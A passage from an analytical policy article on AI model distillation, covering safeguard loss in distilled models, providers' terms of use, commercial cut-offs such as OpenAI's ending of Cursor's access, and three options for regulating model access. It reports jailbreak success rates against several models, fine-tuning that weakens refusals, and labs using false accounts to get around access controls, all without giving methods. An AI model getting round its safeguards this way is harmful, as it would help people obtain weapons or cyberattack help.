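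Successful restrictions could also make Chinese labs more self-reliant later. Chan expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen in the near term, but he thinks a shift to domestic chips could eventually make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Something similar could happen with training data. The Shanghai researchers who trained a Qwen model on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation leaves developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A lab that loses access to Claude may invest in its own data and graders, and American companies would then lose their leverage over it and the evidence its prompts provide.

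### Do distilled models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic also says that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards that US companies train into their models, such as refusing requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It did not publish measurements with this claim.

A model trained on a rival's answers is likely to lack the rival's safety protections. A lab that collects programming answers will see few refusals and has little use for them. Some protections also run as separate programs that screen requests on the provider's servers, so training on the answers can't copy them.

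But the lab decides what safety training to give its own model, and it can use a rival's model to add the restrictions it wants. Anthropic's February post describes DeepSeek asking Claude for "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects.

Tests have found weak safeguards in models from DeepSeek, one of the accused labs. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models.

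But other American models have done much worse. In January 2025, the network-equipment company Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on several models, using an automated method to get past their safeguards. The method succeeded every time against DeepSeek-R1, but also 96% of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has no known history of unauthorised distillation. It succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview. Such comparisons show which models refuse less but can't isolate the effect of distillation, because the developers also differ in how much safety training they do.

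An experiment by Qi and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), comes closer. They fine-tuned a small Llama model, already trained to refuse harmful requests, on ordinary questions with answers written by an OpenAI model. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.3% to about 16%. With answers written by people, the share rose from 0.6% to about 19%. The safeguards weakened about as much without distillation, which suggests that fine-tuning on ordinary tasks was the cause.

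Distillation can pass on some of the teacher model's safeguards. Gudibande and colleagues found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers wrote less toxic text, though they copied its style without its accuracy. A lab that wanted to keep more of the safeguards could leave refusals in the training data.

Publishing a model's weights is a more general problem, since anyone who downloads them can train away the model's refusals. Distillation adds to the danger mainly if it gives the model harmful skills that its developer could not have taught it otherwise. The same is true of military use. CNAS cites a Chinese army unit that has worked with a company on a DeepSeek-based system for psychological warfare against Taiwan. An army with the weights can remove the refusals itself, so distillation adds to the danger only to the extent that it made the model more capable.

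Wildeford and Bearman add that weaker safeguards in China could affect American companies. Some developers decide whether to release a model by asking how much risk it would add beyond what is already available. If a Chinese model already helps people write malicious code, an American company can argue that its own model adds little risk and release it with fewer protections. This could happen with any capable open-weight model, however its developer trained it.

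### Whom do the providers' terms protect?

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. Wildeford and Bearman defend such limits, citing Epoch AI data suggesting that the two companies have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. The companies have to recover that money from customers, and a provider would have less reason to spend so much if rivals could freely train on the results.

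The same terms can protect a provider from competitors who have done nothing deceptive. Suppose a start-up uses Claude to answer tax questions, and its accountants correct 100,000 of the answers. It may want to train a cheaper model on them and stop paying Anthropic. Its right to do so could depend on whether the new model counts as a competitor, and that could change if Anthropic started selling its own tax product. The start-up therefore can't be sure it may train on answers it has paid for and corrected.

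If every leading provider has such terms, a newcomer has to write its own training data or use open-weight models. Thinking Machines, an American lab, reportedly did the latter, using the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. Strict American terms may therefore lead American start-ups to rely on Chinese models.

Universities face similar limits. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples from a Google model for an experiment that taught other researchers much about how models learn to reason. A distillation tool that produces custom versions of the provider's own models can't replace this kind of access, because a university can't inspect or publish those models' weights. Small manufacturers can benefit from distillation too. The Straits Times reports that in January, eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package that supports distillation for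 industrial uses, such as small models for factories. A ban that treats all distillation alike would affect these users as well as the labs.

### Can companies that copied others object to copying?

Computer Weekly points out that the companies complaining about distillation also face accusations of taking training data without permission. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of more than seven million pirated books. Music publishers have sued it for another $3 billion, and OpenAI is fighting 12 copyright cases in New York.

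In 2023, Anthropic told the US Copyright Office that training on copyrighted works was fair partly because it "does not prevent the sale of the original works". Distillation can look worse by that test, since a model trained on Claude's answers may directly replace Claude. But writers and publishers also complain that models like Claude may replace their work.

Anthropic also argued in court that it could not have licensed enough text to train Claude "at any price". A Chinese lab could say the same about Claude's answers, because Anthropic refuses to sell to it.

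Just Security replies that false accounts make the labs' conduct different, and that copyright owners can sue American companies in American courts. It also argues that the US government has its own security interest in stopping distillation, whatever the companies did in the past. That is a good reason for a government to act, but it doesn't settle whether the companies' complaint is fair.

In the books case, *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the judge ruled before the settlement that training on the books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. By the same reasoning, the false accounts used for distillation would be more objectionable than the training. A law based on this distinction could punish deception without giving providers control over everything that others learn from their models.

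### When American companies cut each other off

A provider can also cut off American companies for competitive reasons. In June 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had cut most of the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. At the time, OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained access after another company bought it.

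Two months later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. Wired reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that evaluating rivals' models was standard practice, and Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. Without such an exception, a provider could block the rivals best equipped to check its claims.

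The largest case involves Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. SpaceX, which also owns the AI lab xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end its contract with Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

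OpenAI had some grounds for concern. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models. But OpenAI's explanation relied on the conduct of Musk's other companies, while Cursor and its users would bear the loss. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure".

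The damage to Cursor may be small, because OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic and Anthropic promised to keep increasing its own supply. Cursor's users could still reach OpenAI's models with their own API keys or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. These alternatives protect programmers, but they also mean that a single contract can do little to control access to the models.

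OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, far more than Windsurf got. In both cases, the provider made the decision, and the customer had no independent body to appeal to. If a government made providers responsible for keeping rivals out, the providers could more easily present a commercial decision as a security measure.

### Three policies compared

A government could leave access to contracts, require identity checks above a certain volume, or require a licence for access to the strongest models.

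| Policy | What it would stop | What would get through | Who would bear the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts only | Open use by known rivals | False accounts, resellers and bought transcripts | Customers whose business competes with the provider's, or soon may |
| Identity checks above a volume | Large accounts in false names and careless affiliates | Many small accounts, stolen keys and people paid to lend their names | Large customers, resellers and providers |
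| Licence for the strongest models | Open sales to foreign customers who have no licence | Stolen keys, false American identities and older models | Foreign customers, providers and licensing officials |

Contracts cost the government nothing and can change quickly, but they work best against customers who use their real names. Anthropic could end OpenAI's access because it knew who OpenAI was. It has had much less success cutting off labs that send requests through thousands of false accounts. A government that relied on contracts could still make cut-offs fairer by requiring notice and protecting access for research and safety tests.

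Identity checks that apply only above a set volume of use leave most customers unaffected. Wildeford and Bearman recommend light checks for customers who use an API heavily. Under the November chip rule, chip suppliers should obtain and keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A model provider could ask an aggregator for the same kind of records.

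The rule also requires a licence if a data centre starts using existing chips for a restricted customer, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. Checks on model access would need a similar provision, because a customer that passes a check at sign-up may later change owners, as Cursor did. Providers would also have to add up activity across linked accounts to catch usage as small as Moonshot's.

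A licence requirement would give the government the most control, since a provider couldn't sell to a foreign customer without permission. It would also burden the most people who have done nothing wrong. If 200,000 foreign businesses wanted the strongest models, the Bureau of Industry and Security would receive five times the roughly 40,000 applications it has handled in a typical recent year. The government could exempt customers in allied countries, but resellers and affiliates would then sign up from those countries.

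Requiring a licence for only the strongest models might also do little to stop distillation. OpenThoughts reports better results from a weaker teacher with carefully prepared data, and Anthropic says Z.ai switched to other models after failing with Fable. A lab could keep learning from an older Claude model while its competitors waited for licences to use the latest one. Such a licence makes more sense for models with dangerous skills that older ones lack, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, because even a few successful requests could do serious harm.
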